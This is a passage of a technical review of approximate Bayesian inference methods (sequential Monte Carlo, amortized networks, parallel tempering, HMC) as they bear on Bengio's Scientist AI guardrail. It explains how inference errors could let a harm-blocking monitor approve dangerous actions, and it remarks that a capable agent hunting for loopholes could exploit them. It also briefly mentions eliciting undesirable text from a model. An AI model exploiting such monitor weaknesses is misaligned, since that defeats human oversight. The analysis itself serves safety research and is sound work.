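In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) steered open models from Meta's Llama 3 family on four tasks, using sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 41.9% at stating the goal behind a plan for stacking blocks, from 21.3% to 40.7% at data science in Python, and from 53.1% to 62.0% at turning questions into database queries. On the fourth task, designing drug-like molecules, the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 on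 a scale from 0 to 1. On three of the tasks, resampling along the way did at least as well as plain importance sampling with ten times as many particles.

Loula and colleagues also checked whether better inference explained the gains. On a representative problem from each task, the methods that scored best generally came closest to the intended posterior. Across problems, an answer's estimated probability correlated with its score at about 0.8 on three tasks but only 0.37 on data science, where the weights were a poor guide to which programs were right.

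In these experiments the likelihood came from outside the language model, through checks that are available for few questions about the world. For the block-stacking task, a simulator ran the true plan and checked whether the result fitted the proposed goal. For data science, the system ran each unfinished program on a test case that came with the task, and the task's test cases also decided the final score.

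Some tasks give no useful signal until the text is complete, so there is no direct way to weight partial texts. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to estimate how well a partial text will score on average once the model has finished it, and the program uses that estimate as an early weight. If the estimate were perfect, each step would follow the posterior exactly and divergence would not accumulate. A poor estimate wastes particles but leaves the final target unchanged, because the last weight uses the true score. They applied the method to eliciting undesirable text from a model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling gaps in a text.

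They also supply a check for missed explanations that needs one exact draw from the posterior. Simulated worlds like those used to train amortized networks can provide it, because the hypothesis that generated each world's data is an exact draw from the posterior given that data. On average, an ordinary run gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the normalizing sum, and a run that includes the exact draw gives an upper bound. With the million hypotheses and 1,000 draws, the true value is 0 and the two bounds are about −0.7 and 2.8. This wide gap reveals the missed explanations, which the effective sample size did not. Real data come with no exact draw, so a developer could run this check only on simulated cases.

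In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) let a language model design the procedure. For each kind of task, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short program for extending and weighing the text, and a Llama model with only 1 billion weights ran it with 32 particles. The small model did much better this way but did not match OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length. On sentences that had to meet awkward constraints, such as an exact number of characters, the small model alone succeeded 4% of the time, GPT-4o alone 24%, the combination 81% and o1 95%. On a set of harder puzzles, including poems and travel plans, the figures were 8%, 25%, 42% and 82%, in the same order. The combination's sentences were also less coherent than GPT-4o's, scoring 5.7 out of 10 against 9.1.

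Researchers have since turned to parallel reasoning, in which a language model follows many lines of thought at once. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) studies this setting. The teams led by Lew, Loula and Grand steered models with at most 70 billion weights, mostly to produce text that met a rule, which is easier to check than an explanation of the world.

### When a model supplies the weights

Grand and colleagues found that adding particles can make results worse when the weights come from a language model. On the task of writing a sentence that contains certain given words, the success rate fell once they used more than eight particles. The program weighted each particle by the probability the small model gave its text. The model gave the required words low probability, so resampling after every word threw out the particles that contained them. Using more particles brought the output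 closer to the target set by these weights, which was the wrong one for the task.

The likelihood of a hypothesis about the world would nearly always come from a model, which can be wrong. Suppose the scoring model underestimates the likelihood of hypothesis 2 by a factor of ten, so that its product is 0.003 instead of 0.03. Its share then falls from 1/2 to 9%, which is further from the correct value than the 20% the language model gave it before weighing. Such errors multiply over the evidence. A bias of 0.1 nats per record, always against the same hypothesis, lowers its odds by a factor of 22,000 after 100 records. More draws do not reduce this error, and the effective sample size can be large despite it.

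The denominator of the weight, the probability of the proposal, is also hard to compute. Lew and colleagues suggest letting the model reason before it proposes, as most current frontier models do, which should give better proposals. But the probability of a proposal is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, so a program can only estimate it. A model can also express one hypothesis in hundreds of ways. If the program divides the prior of the whole hypothesis by the probability of one phrasing, the weight may be hundreds of times too large. Loula and colleagues added up the weights of answers that mean the same thing, which is easy for database queries but harder for theories in ordinary sentences.

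### How the Explainer differs

Unlike the hybrid, which proposes answers, the Explainer in Bengio's 2026 design proposes questions. It names a statement such as "theory B is true", and the Predictor averages its harm estimates over the two possible answers. That average is valid whichever statement the Explainer picks, so the system doesn't need to know or correct for the probability of each proposal, which is hard to determine for reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues accordingly describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a source of truth.

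A poor proposer still causes errors in this design. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.3 when the Explainer mentions theory B and 0.1 when it mentions something irrelevant. If the Explainer mentions B one time in ten, the average is 0.12, and no weighting corrects it towards 0.3. Scoring errors are as serious as in the hybrid. If the Predictor gives B a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the estimated risk is 0.03 instead of 0.3, even when the Explainer mentions B every time. The design's advantage is that training is supposed to improve the scores, whereas a hybrid takes them from a model that was not trained for scoring. A developer could also combine the two by using a trained Predictor to weigh an ordinary language model's proposals.

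A convincing test of the hybrid would use a frontier model as the proposer, hypotheses written in ordinary sentences, and likelihoods from a model instead of a checker. Researchers could generate small worlds whose exact posterior they can calculate, make the hypotheses longer, and record how many particles it takes to bring the error in a probability below a threshold such as 0.03. The method scales if doubling the length roughly doubles the number of particles. If each doubling instead squares that number, from 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, the exponential limit still applies. Some of the worlds should follow a hypothesis to which the language model assigns a low probability, to measure how often the model fails to propose it. Researchers should compare the hybrid with the same model using the same compute to reason directly to an answer, because that is what AI companies already sell.

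## How far an amortized posterior falls short of the true one

One network that answers every query saves computation, but it may answer a particular query worse than a fit made for that query alone. Researchers measure the shortfall with the *evidence lower bound*. For data x, a hidden variable z and an approximate posterior q, the bound is

L(q) = the average under q of log [p(x, z) / q(z)]

where p(x, z) is prior times likelihood. L(q) is lower than the log evidence, log p(x), by exactly the KL divergence between q and the true posterior, averaged under q. Let q* be the best distribution for this case among all those the network is able to output. The shortfall then splits in two:

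log p(x) − L(q) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)]

The first bracket is the *variational gap*, which remains because the chosen family of distributions does not contain the true posterior. The second is the *amortization gap*, which arises because the shared network approximates the posterior less well than a separate fit for each data point would.

Suppose an action does harm only if a valve is stuck and its alarm is off. Prior times likelihood is 0.0064 if both are true, 0.0064 if neither is, and 0.0016 for each of the two mixed cases. These sum to 0.016, so the posterior probability of harm is 0.0064/0.016 = 0.4. Suppose a network outputs one probability for the valve and one for the alarm, and treats the two as independent. Its best possible output is 0.5 for each, so its estimate of harm is 0.25. The log evidence is −4.135 and the variational lower bound is −4.358, which leaves a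 variational gap of 0.223 nats. If the shared network actually outputs 0.3 for each, the bound falls to −4.412. The additional amortization gap is only 0.054 nats, but the estimate of harm drops to 0.09, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.1 would now allow the action.

### Which gap was larger in 2018

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps in networks that model images of handwritten digits, images of clothing and simplified colour photographs. The exact log evidence was out of reach, so they estimated it with long sampling runs. To find q*, they optimised the approximation separately for each image, which took so much computation that they did it for only 1,000 digits, 1,000 clothing images and 100 photographs. They compared a simple family, bell curves with no correlations, with a flexible one based on a *normalizing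 flow*, which bends a simple distribution into a more complicated shape through a series of invertible steps. The gaps, in nats, were:

| Images | Family | Variational gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Bell curves | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Bell curves | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs | Bell curves | 14.75 | 37.47 |
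| Photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The amortization gap made up about half of the total gap on images of digits, and 72% of it on photographs when the approximate posterior was Gaussian. Enlarging the encoder, the network that does the inference, from 200 to 500 units per layer cut the amortization gap by 17% to 47% on images of digits and clothing.

These figures are for images the networks had trained on. On new clothing images, a larger encoder overfitted, and its bound was well below that of a model with a flow. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argued for limiting the encoder's capacity for similar reasons. A network that trains on fresh simulations is less likely to overfit, which is part of the appeal of Bengio's proposal.

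The variational gaps are small partly because the model of the images trains together with the encoder and learns to have posteriors that the encoder can match. On digits, the best bell-curve approximation fell 1.4 nats short when the model had trained with bell curves, but 24.6 nats short when it had trained with the flexible family. A Scientist AI that learned its theories together with its inference machine could also drift towards theories whose posteriors are easy to approximate, and a small gap would not reveal the drift.

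### What newer networks lose

Transformers that make predictions from small tables have no variational gap on yes/no questions, since they can output any probability, so all their error comes from amortization. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, trained versions of TabICLv2 on simulated tables whose labels came from a random neural network with 369 weights. The network was small enough for MCMC to give a good reference posterior, though each table took 24 chains of 60,000 steps.

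The networks came very close to the reference on average. With 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs, mostly near the boundary between the two classes, accounted for more than 80% of the remaining error. With 4,096 rows, the network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains' predictions for more than a third of inputs. The network was still well calibrated when averaged over inputs, so a calibration test would not have found these errors.

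The researchers then multiplied the input features by 1.5, 2 or 3, which makes the inputs unusual without changing the rule that produces the labels. The gap grew with the multiplier at every table size of 64 rows or more. A guardrail would have this problem whenever an AI agent proposed an unfamiliar action.

Developers have no reference posterior for the simulators they use in practice, but they can compare networks trained separately on the same simulator. This comparison detects only the part of the amortization error that averaging the networks would remove. For example, if the true posterior probability is 0.3 and two networks output 0.2 and 0.4, their average is correct and their disagreement reveals the error. If both output 0.1, the comparison misses the error.

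Hülskamp and colleagues found that adding simulated tables beyond about 10,000 reduced the share of real test rows on which two networks chose different classes only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Enlarging the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million weights lowered it from 7.5% to 5.9%. They suggest that the remaining disagreement is on inputs that are rare in the simulations and so contribute little to the training loss.

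Work on other kinds of network points to further causes. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trains one flow model to answer several types of query about a simulator. On a predator-prey model, its accuracy fell furthest below that of models trained on a single type of query when it answered the query with the most dimensions, which received only 20% of the training. The Predictor would have to divide its training among far more types of query.

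The architecture can also limit how closely an amortized posterior matches the true one. A *neural process* predicts a function from a few observed points, and a common design summarises those points by averaging their features. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) proves for a simple case that part of the amortization gap then shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points. This is because the width of the posterior depends on products of features, which are lost in the average. Averaging the products as well improves the rate to 1/n².

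Training can also get stuck in a local optimum. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) traces some errors to one involving the part of a network that summarises the data and the part that infers from the summary, and it offers a diagnostic to tell which part failed.

### What closing the gap costs per query

A more flexible family adds only a few layers to each query, and it can reduce the amortization gap as well as the variational gap. Cremer and colleagues froze a trained model of digits and fitted new encoders with no hidden layers to it. Replacing Gaussian approximate posteriors with a flow cut the amortization gap from 43.22 nats to 12.86 and the variational gap from 1.91 to 0.43, so the flow helped mainly by giving the shared encoder more capacity.

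Averaging several networks multiplies the computation per query by the number of networks. In Hülskamp and colleagues' tests, an ensemble did better than its average member at every size, and it roughly matched a single network of the next size up. Eight networks with 2 million weights each, for example, did about as well as one with 7.5 million. The ensemble is therefore less efficient at query time, though its members can train in parallel.

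Another repair is to start from the network's answer and optimise it for the case at hand. In the full version, Cremer and colleagues used 100 samples per step and stopped only after about 1,000 steps without improvement, which is at least 100,000 evaluations of the model per image. A short version might suit a Predictor. Ten steps with four explanations of 250 tokens each, counting a training step as three forward passes, is equivalent to 30,000 tokens, somewhat more than DeepSeek's reasoning model used per question. That much computation would be reasonable for a dangerous decision but not for routine ones.

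Importance reweighting, which the hybrid systems use, also works on an amortized posterior. In the valve example, the weights are 0.0064/0.09 = 0.071 if both facts are true, 0.0016/0.21 = 0.0076 for each mixed case, and 0.0064/0.49 = 0.013 if neither is true. Weighting the network's draws this way brings the estimated probability of harm back to about 0.4. A hundred weighted draws are equivalent to about 45 draws from the true posterior, and they require a hundred likelihood evaluations.

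If the network had output the exact posterior, every ratio would have been 0.016. *Self-consistency losses* train the network to make the ratios equal. They need no true answers, so developers can apply them to real data, and they add no computation to a query. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) reports nearly unbiased posteriors for data far outside the training simulations. The method needs a network that can quickly compute the probability of any candidate, which rules out some flexible flows for now. If the candidates all come from the network itself, the ratios can be equal even when the network misses an entire explanation.

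A network may also fail because the new data have a different format from the simulations. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a network that took data from experiments with two conditions and inferred how people make quick decisions. For experiments with more conditions, the researchers split the data into pairs of conditions, ran the network on each pair and combined the posteriors by weighted averaging. This was about as accurate as MCMC and took several orders of magnitude less computation. The method relies on the trials being independent, whereas documents often copy one another. It also suits posteriors with a single peak, because averaging draws from two rival explanations gives a compromise that may fit neither.

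*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a cascade that accepts the network's draws if they pass a check, reweights them if they don't, and falls back on MCMC, starting from those draws, if reweighting fails too. Running MCMC on every dataset in its experiments would have taken about 10 days on a graphics processor. According to Radev, Schmitt and colleagues' 2023 description of their software BayesFlow, a trained network typically answers in well below a second. The check sometimes accepts poor draws, so when the stakes are high, an analyst can send every case through the slower stages.

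Reweighting, MCMC and optimisation of the bound all require prior times likelihood for each candidate. Scientific simulators often provide it, or a network can learn it. A Scientist AI could feasibly compute it only for theories that concern a few records. Bengio and colleagues propose repairs that avoid this calculation. The system would generate explanations at run time to improve its answer, and if a query looked like an attack, it could generate synthetic cases and adjust its probabilities for that query. They do not estimate how much computation these repairs would take.

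### Does only compute limit the accuracy?

The 2025 paper argues that only compute limits an inference machine, because its world model can generate unlimited training examples. Bengio and colleagues add that a larger network will always do better. The evidence supports them on the error caused by a limited number of examples. Hülskamp and colleagues found that this error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of simulated tables. *CogFormer* (2026), which covers a family of models of human decisions with one system, reports that the gap to the true posterior narrowed as training grew from 6.4 million to 32 million simulated datasets, though it stayed larger for models with more parameters.

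The argument applies less directly to the other errors. More simulations cannot restore information that an architecture discards, although a better architecture can preserve it. Larger networks and longer training are not guaranteed to find the best weights, and the persistent disagreement between separately trained networks suggests that they often don't. Rare cases also need far more training. If one query in a million resembles a particular dangerous query, a network needs about a billion simulations to see a thousand like it, unless the developer knows which cases to generate more often.

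The Scientist AI is also still limited by real data, because it has to learn its simulator from that data. Hülskamp and colleagues divide a deployed network's error into several parts, and the part caused by a wrong prior remains even if the network perfectly matches the posterior that prior implies.

None of these studies varies training compute over a wide enough range. Hülskamp and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed in their data experiment, and their networks differed in size by only a factor of six. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) offers a better template. It plots the error of networks that replace a slow particle-physics calculation against training compute, network size and the number of examples. Those networks do not approximate posteriors, but the same plots for the amortization gap would show how much compute a given accuracy requires.

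The test problems would need exact answers, which are feasible to compute for 30 yes/no statements. Even with no helpful structure, there are about a billion combinations, so a machine that evaluates a billion per second could solve 100,000 test queries in about 30 hours. Researchers could train networks of a million to a billion weights on problems with 10, 20 and 30 statements. They could then record the average gap between the network's answer and the exact one, the gap on the rarest 1% of queries, and how often a network answers below 0.1 when the true probability is above 0.2. If the compute needed for a fixed accuracy grows like a modest power of the number of statements, Bengio's argument holds in practice. If the compute doubles with each added statement, going from 30 statements to 80 would multiply it by 2 to the power 50, or about a million billion.

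## Whether approximate samplers miss whole explanations

An approximate posterior can be accurate about every theory it contains and still omit a whole family of theories. The usual measure of accuracy barely changes when this happens, because it averages only over the theories the approximation produces.

### What a 1% explanation costs

Suppose an approximation q covers a region that holds a share w of the posterior p and gives everything outside it a probability of zero. If q matches p inside the region, then q(x) = p(x)/w there, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. The ratio of q to p is 1/w for every theory that q can produce, so

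KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] = log(1/w) = −log w

If q omits an explanation with a posterior probability of 1%, w is 0.99 and the divergence averaged under q is 0.01 nats. Every amortization gap in Cremer and colleagues' comparison of image models was more than 100 times as large. The divergence would be infinite if it were averaged under p instead.

Suppose an action is certain to do harm under the omitted explanation and safe under every other one. The posterior probability of harm is 0.01, but the approximation gives 0. A guardrail that blocks severe harms with a probability above 0.001 would approve the action. Under Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definition of epistemic caution, this would count as a failure only at a level below 0.01.

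No number of draws from q will include the 1% explanation, but exact draws from the posterior can. As with ensemble members, 299 independent exact draws give a 95% chance of including it, and around 2,500 are enough to estimate its weight to within about a fifth.

The divergence averaged under p protects less against missed explanations than it seems to, because a network seldom gives a theory a probability of exactly zero. If q gives the explanation a probability of one in a million, this divergence is about 0.08 nats. That is eight times the penalty from the usual divergence but still easy to miss during training.

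### Why random walks get stuck

An MCMC walk visits theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so we can calculate how long it stays stuck in one family of explanations. Suppose every route from the main family to the one that predicts harm passes through poor theories with a combined probability of one in a billion. The walk can then cross at most about once in a billion steps. At 1,000 steps per second, that is one crossing every 12 days at best, and the walk needs many crossings to get the proportions of the two families right.

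*Parallel tempering* runs several walks at once on flattened copies of the posterior. Each walk compares theories by their score (prior times likelihood) raised to a power β. The coldest walk has β = 1 and follows the posterior itself. If theories in the valley score a billionth as high as those at the peaks, a hot walk with β = 0.1 treats them as scoring an eighth as high, and crosses easily. Neighbouring walks regularly propose to swap their current theories, and accept with probability

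min(1, [score of hotter walk's theory / score of colder walk's theory]^(β_cold − β_hot))

If two walks use powers of 1 and 0.9, and the hotter walk's theory scores a hundredth as high as the colder walk's, they swap theories with probability 0.63. A series of swaps can bring a theory from the far side of a low-probability region to the coldest walk, and the swap rule keeps the proportions of sampled theories correct in the long run.

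Larger problems need more walks. If the two theories' scores differ by a factor of 10^30, the same spacing gives a swap only one time in a thousand. Closer spacing makes swaps more likely, but each extra walk needs its own likelihood calculations. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) reports that pooling information across many parallel walks makes trapping much less common, though the valleys remain hard to cross.

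Most of this work concerns continuous quantities, but theories made of statements are discrete. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) applied tempering to discrete problems, including a type of Boltzmann machine. When all the samplers started in one mode, the tempered one converged faster because the others got stuck there. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a search over theories. It runs an evolutionary search at several temperatures, with hot searches exploring widely and cold ones refining the results.

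### How training loses an explanation

Learned samplers have a related problem called *mode collapse*. A network that minimises the usual divergence trains on theories it generated itself. According to *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025), if the network finds only a few modes early in training, the loss tends to reinforce them. The paper proposes training in small steps that keep each new sampler close to the previous one.

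GFlowNets, which the 2025 version of Scientist AI builds on, can train on theories from any source, a practice called *off-policy* training. In simplified form, one of their losses, *trajectory balance*, is

loss(x) = [log Ẑ + log q(x) − log score(x)]²

where Ẑ is the network's estimate of the normalizing sum. Suppose the network omits the 1% explanation and its Ẑ is 1% too low. Then Ẑ × q(x) equals the score for every theory it generates, and its loss on its own samples is exactly zero. So a loss of zero guarantees the exact posterior only if training also covers theories that the network would not generate.

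Training would expose the error if it reached the missing theory even once. If the theory's probability should be 0.01 and the network gives it 10^−12, the loss is about 530. Developers can make this more likely by sampling from the network at a higher temperature, randomly editing theories, or running a tempered walk alongside training. They can also store good theories in a *replay buffer* and keep training on them so that the network keeps generating them. But neither the loss nor the buffer helps with a theory that no part of the search has reached.

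Exploration may not be enough either. In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) trained learned samplers on a standard test with 40 modes. The networks' samples covered every mode at the start, yet most networks collapsed unless they could use the gradient of the target's log probability, which points each sample toward higher probability. When trained with trajectory balance, one sampler's distance from the true distribution was 0.05 with the gradient and 4.4 without it. Giving the network the log probability instead of its gradient did not help.

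A network without the gradient did better when it began close to the right answer. Trajectory balance then reached a distance of 0.015, while the usual divergence still lost modes and ended at 0.33. So a GFlowNet loss can preserve a good approximation that it could not have found from scratch. This matters for a Scientist AI because a theory written in sentences has no gradient. Hu and colleagues' experiments on reasoning avoided this problem by starting from a pretrained language model, which neither version of the Scientist AI does.

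### Learned samplers against classical ones

Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, compared a dozen methods on problems with known modes. They scored coverage from 0, when all samples fall in one mode, to 1, when samples fall evenly across all of them. On a mixture of 40 bell curves in two dimensions, every method except a single bell curve reached all the modes. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only samplers based on diffusion did. The researchers also used trained models of digit and clothing images as targets, each with ten kinds of image as modes. This table shows some of the methods:

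| Method | Coverage, digits (196 dimensions) | Coverage, clothing (784 dimensions) | Error in log of normalizing sum, clothing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.16 | 0.22 | 8 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.87 | 0.00 | 11,742 |
| Flow with annealing (FAB) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 351 |
| Diffusion sampler (DDS) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1,580 |

A coverage of 0.62 is about what a sampler would score if it spread its samples evenly over four of the ten kinds. On the clothing images, the two methods with the smallest errors in the normalizing sum lost most of the modes. A developer who chose a sampler by that measure, or by the evidence lower bound, would have picked one of the worst at coverage.

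*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) uses a simpler test with two modes that hold 2/3 and 1/3 of the probability. The test was repeated with the modes farther apart and in more dimensions. Once a substantial barrier separated the modes, an ordinary MCMC walk stayed in the mode where it started. Variational fits with a normalizing flow collapsed to one mode unless the modes nearly touched and the dimension was low. Every collapsed run gave the same wrong answer, so a developer who repeated the run to check it would have seen no variation.

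The classical tempered methods did much better. Sequential Monte Carlo, which here moved its samples gradually from an easy distribution to the target, recovered the proportions accurately, as did parallel tempering. Both got worse when the distance between modes and the dimension rose together. Parallel tempering deteriorated more slowly but used about 20 times as much computation. A diffusion method that estimates its steps by MCMC instead of learning them did best, while the diffusion method with a trained network did worse as the problem grew.

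Sequential Monte Carlo did well in this test but badly in Blessing and colleagues' higher-dimensional ones, which used different problems and tuning. Grenioux and colleagues gave Sequential Monte Carlo a near-optimal sequence of steps and tuned all the samplers with draws from the true distribution. They point out that nobody would have such draws in practice. Their results therefore show roughly the best each method can do, and a Scientist AI would have to work without this tuning.

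Classical methods still have the advantage on computation. He and colleagues found that almost all the learned samplers they tested needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations of the target than running parallel tempering and then fitting a diffusion model to its samples. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, still call parallel tempering the gold standard, though their experiments suggest that combining it with diffusion could achieve a better trade-off. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) uses learned samplers to help neighbouring walks swap more often. It reports better samples for less computation, while keeping the classical method's long-run guarantee.

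These results suggest that a developer should run a tempered search and train the network on what it finds. The network would still answer queries quickly, but the search would have to score every theory it visited, which takes a lot of computation when a theory affects much of the training data.

Checking a finished sampler may take less computation than running a more thorough one. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes an audit that searches for the target's modes to estimate how much probability a sampler is missing, without knowing the true answer. Parallel tempering at 16 temperatures also found the missing probability, to four decimal places, but used 15.7 times as much computation as the audit. A shorter run used 5.2 times as much as the audit and was off by 0.012, which is more than the total probability of a 1% explanation. The audit cannot detect missing modes that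 its own search fails to find.

### Seeding the search with human theories

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They concede that there is "never any guarantee that they will find all of them". They propose giving the system all existing human theories and scoring each one, so that it cannot neglect any of them. They also expect the network to learn patterns in where good theories lie and guess at others it has not visited.

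Seeding should help a guardrail a lot, because people have already described many ways actions do harm. The 2026 design has something similar built in, because the system must consider whether each recorded claim is true, including any explanation someone has written down.

But walks started at known modes can describe each mode accurately and still get the modes' relative weights wrong, as Grenioux and colleagues note. If half the walks start in the family that predicts harm and never leave, half the samples will predict harm whether that family's posterior probability is 1% or 99%. Prior times likelihood gives the relative weight of a single, fully specified theory, but a family of theories with unknown parameters requires a marginal likelihood. Training can also lose a seeded theory. He and colleagues' networks lost modes they had covered at the start, so the seeds would have to stay in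 the replay buffer.

Sometimes nobody has proposed the theory that matters. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, but Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not propose until 1974 that these chemicals destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A guardrail seeded with every theory from 1930 would have contained much of the relevant chemistry but not that explanation.

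For such cases the network would have to generalise. Suppose an explanation of a fault names one of 100 components and one of 50 causes. A network that has found corrosion in 30 metal components can reasonably propose it for a metal component it has never examined. But that pattern is no evidence for an unrelated cause, such as a software error that occurs only on leap days. Finding every peak of an arbitrary function is NP-hard, so the network's success will depend on how regular the space of real theories is.

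The 2026 paper acknowledges that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries, which it compares to the untested conditions where experiments sometimes overturn an established theory. The rarity of these queries offers less protection when the guardrail monitors a capable agent, because an agent that looks for loopholes could make them common.

### A test with planted explanations

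Researchers could measure whether a sampler misses whole explanations by building a test posterior over 200 yes/no statements. The posterior would be a mixture of several families of theories, each centred on a different combination of answers, with weights the researchers choose. They would give the sampler only the total score of each theory it evaluated. Because they chose the weights, they would know the exact answer without summing over 2^200 combinations.

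In each of these worlds, only one family would predict harm, and it would hold 1%, 5% or 20% of the posterior. The researchers would vary how many statements separate it from the main family, whether its position follows a pattern shared with other families, and whether it appears among the seeds. They would give an amortized network and parallel tempering the same number of score evaluations, including those used in training, and would not use the true answer to tune either method. They would record how often each method found the planted family and how far its estimate of harm was from the truth. If a method found the family in all of 299 worlds, the researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such families.

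If the network found unseeded families that followed a pattern, that would directly support Bengio and colleagues' reply, but it would still be unclear how often dangerous explanations follow a pattern. If it found only the seeded families, it would cover no more than the list, and a language model prompted to think of dangers might produce a list with less computation.

A harder experiment would use a real theory. Researchers could remove plate tectonics from the seeds and the training text, keep the observations of coastlines, fossils and earthquakes, and test whether the system gave moving continents a substantial probability. A failure would be informative, but a success would be hard to interpret, because removing every trace of the theory from the text would be very difficult.

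## Bayesian inference over neural network weights

Nobody has yet built a large posterior over theories, but researchers have worked for decades on posteriors over the weights of neural networks. Each hypothesis is one setting of all the weights. The prior on each weight is usually a Gaussian centered at zero, and the likelihood is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels. A prediction is the average output of networks whose weights are drawn from the posterior.

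### Rolling a ball through the space of weights

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) is an MCMC method that makes long moves. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where prior times likelihood is high. The program gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a fixed time, and proposes the endpoint as the next sample. The ball's total energy (height plus energy of motion) should stay constant, so any change is a simulation error. If the energy has risen by 0.5, the program accepts the new sample with probability e^−0.5, or 61%, and otherwise repeats the old one. This correction makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run.

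Each small step along the path requires computing the slope of the surface, which depends on every training example. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, using 40,960 training photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They set each path's length to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation of 0.447, or about 0.7, and simulated it in steps of 0.00001. Each sample therefore took 70,248 passes over the data, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

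The full run of three HMC chains took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, about 120,000 times the 500 passes used to train an ordinary network. Language models are trained on most of their text about once, so with the same number of steps, one HMC sample of a language model's weights would take as much computation as 70,000 pretraining runs. Izmailov and colleagues intended HMC as a reference for what the posterior predicts, not as a practical method.

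### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

HMC classified 89.6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 83.4% for a single ordinary network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. It was also the most accurate method for classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Individual sampled networks were often overconfident. For some photographs, the chain alternated between networks that gave the right label a probability near one and networks that gave it a probability near zero. The averaged predictions were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

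Izmailov and colleagues made this comparison without data augmentation, a standard technique that adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images, because augmentation has no clear meaning as a likelihood. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a very similar network in the ordinary way, with augmentation and all 50,000 training photographs, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. Augmentation probably improves accuracy by more than the six points HMC gained.

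HMC did badly on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. It got 70.9% right, about the same as a single network (71.0%) and well below the ensemble (77.0%). On noisy handwritten digits, a single HMC sample scored around 20% at a noise level where an ordinary network scored nearly 60%.

Later in 2021, Izmailov and other colleagues traced much of this weakness to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corners of handwritten-digit images are always black, so the weights attached to those pixels never affect a training prediction, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3 reaches 100 such pixels, the input to the next unit changes randomly by about 3. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these unused weights to zero, so the same noise has no effect through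 them. The Bayesian network fails here because its posterior is correct for a prior that describes images poorly.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues had already found a case in which the posterior predicted worse than ordinary training. They studied *tempered* posteriors, which raise prior times likelihood to the power 1/T:

p_T(weights | data) ∝ [p(data | weights) × p(weights)]^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting all the evidence ten times. If two explanations have posterior probabilities of 95% and 5%, this raises the odds in favor of the first from 19:1 to about 6 trillion:1.

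Wenzel and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the true posterior predicted worse than a single ordinary network, while temperatures below 0.1 gave much better predictions. On film reviews, the best temperature was between 0.01 and 0.2. They asked why anyone should seek better approximations to the true posterior if it is poor. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC on small networks, and changing the batch size made little difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a network with weights drawn at random from it tended to assign nearly every photograph to the same few classes. But changing the width of the prior did not remove the advantage of low temperatures.

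Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. In their HMC runs on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had found the effect on the same reviews without augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain that result. The two teams also used different samplers and priors, which could account for the disagreement.

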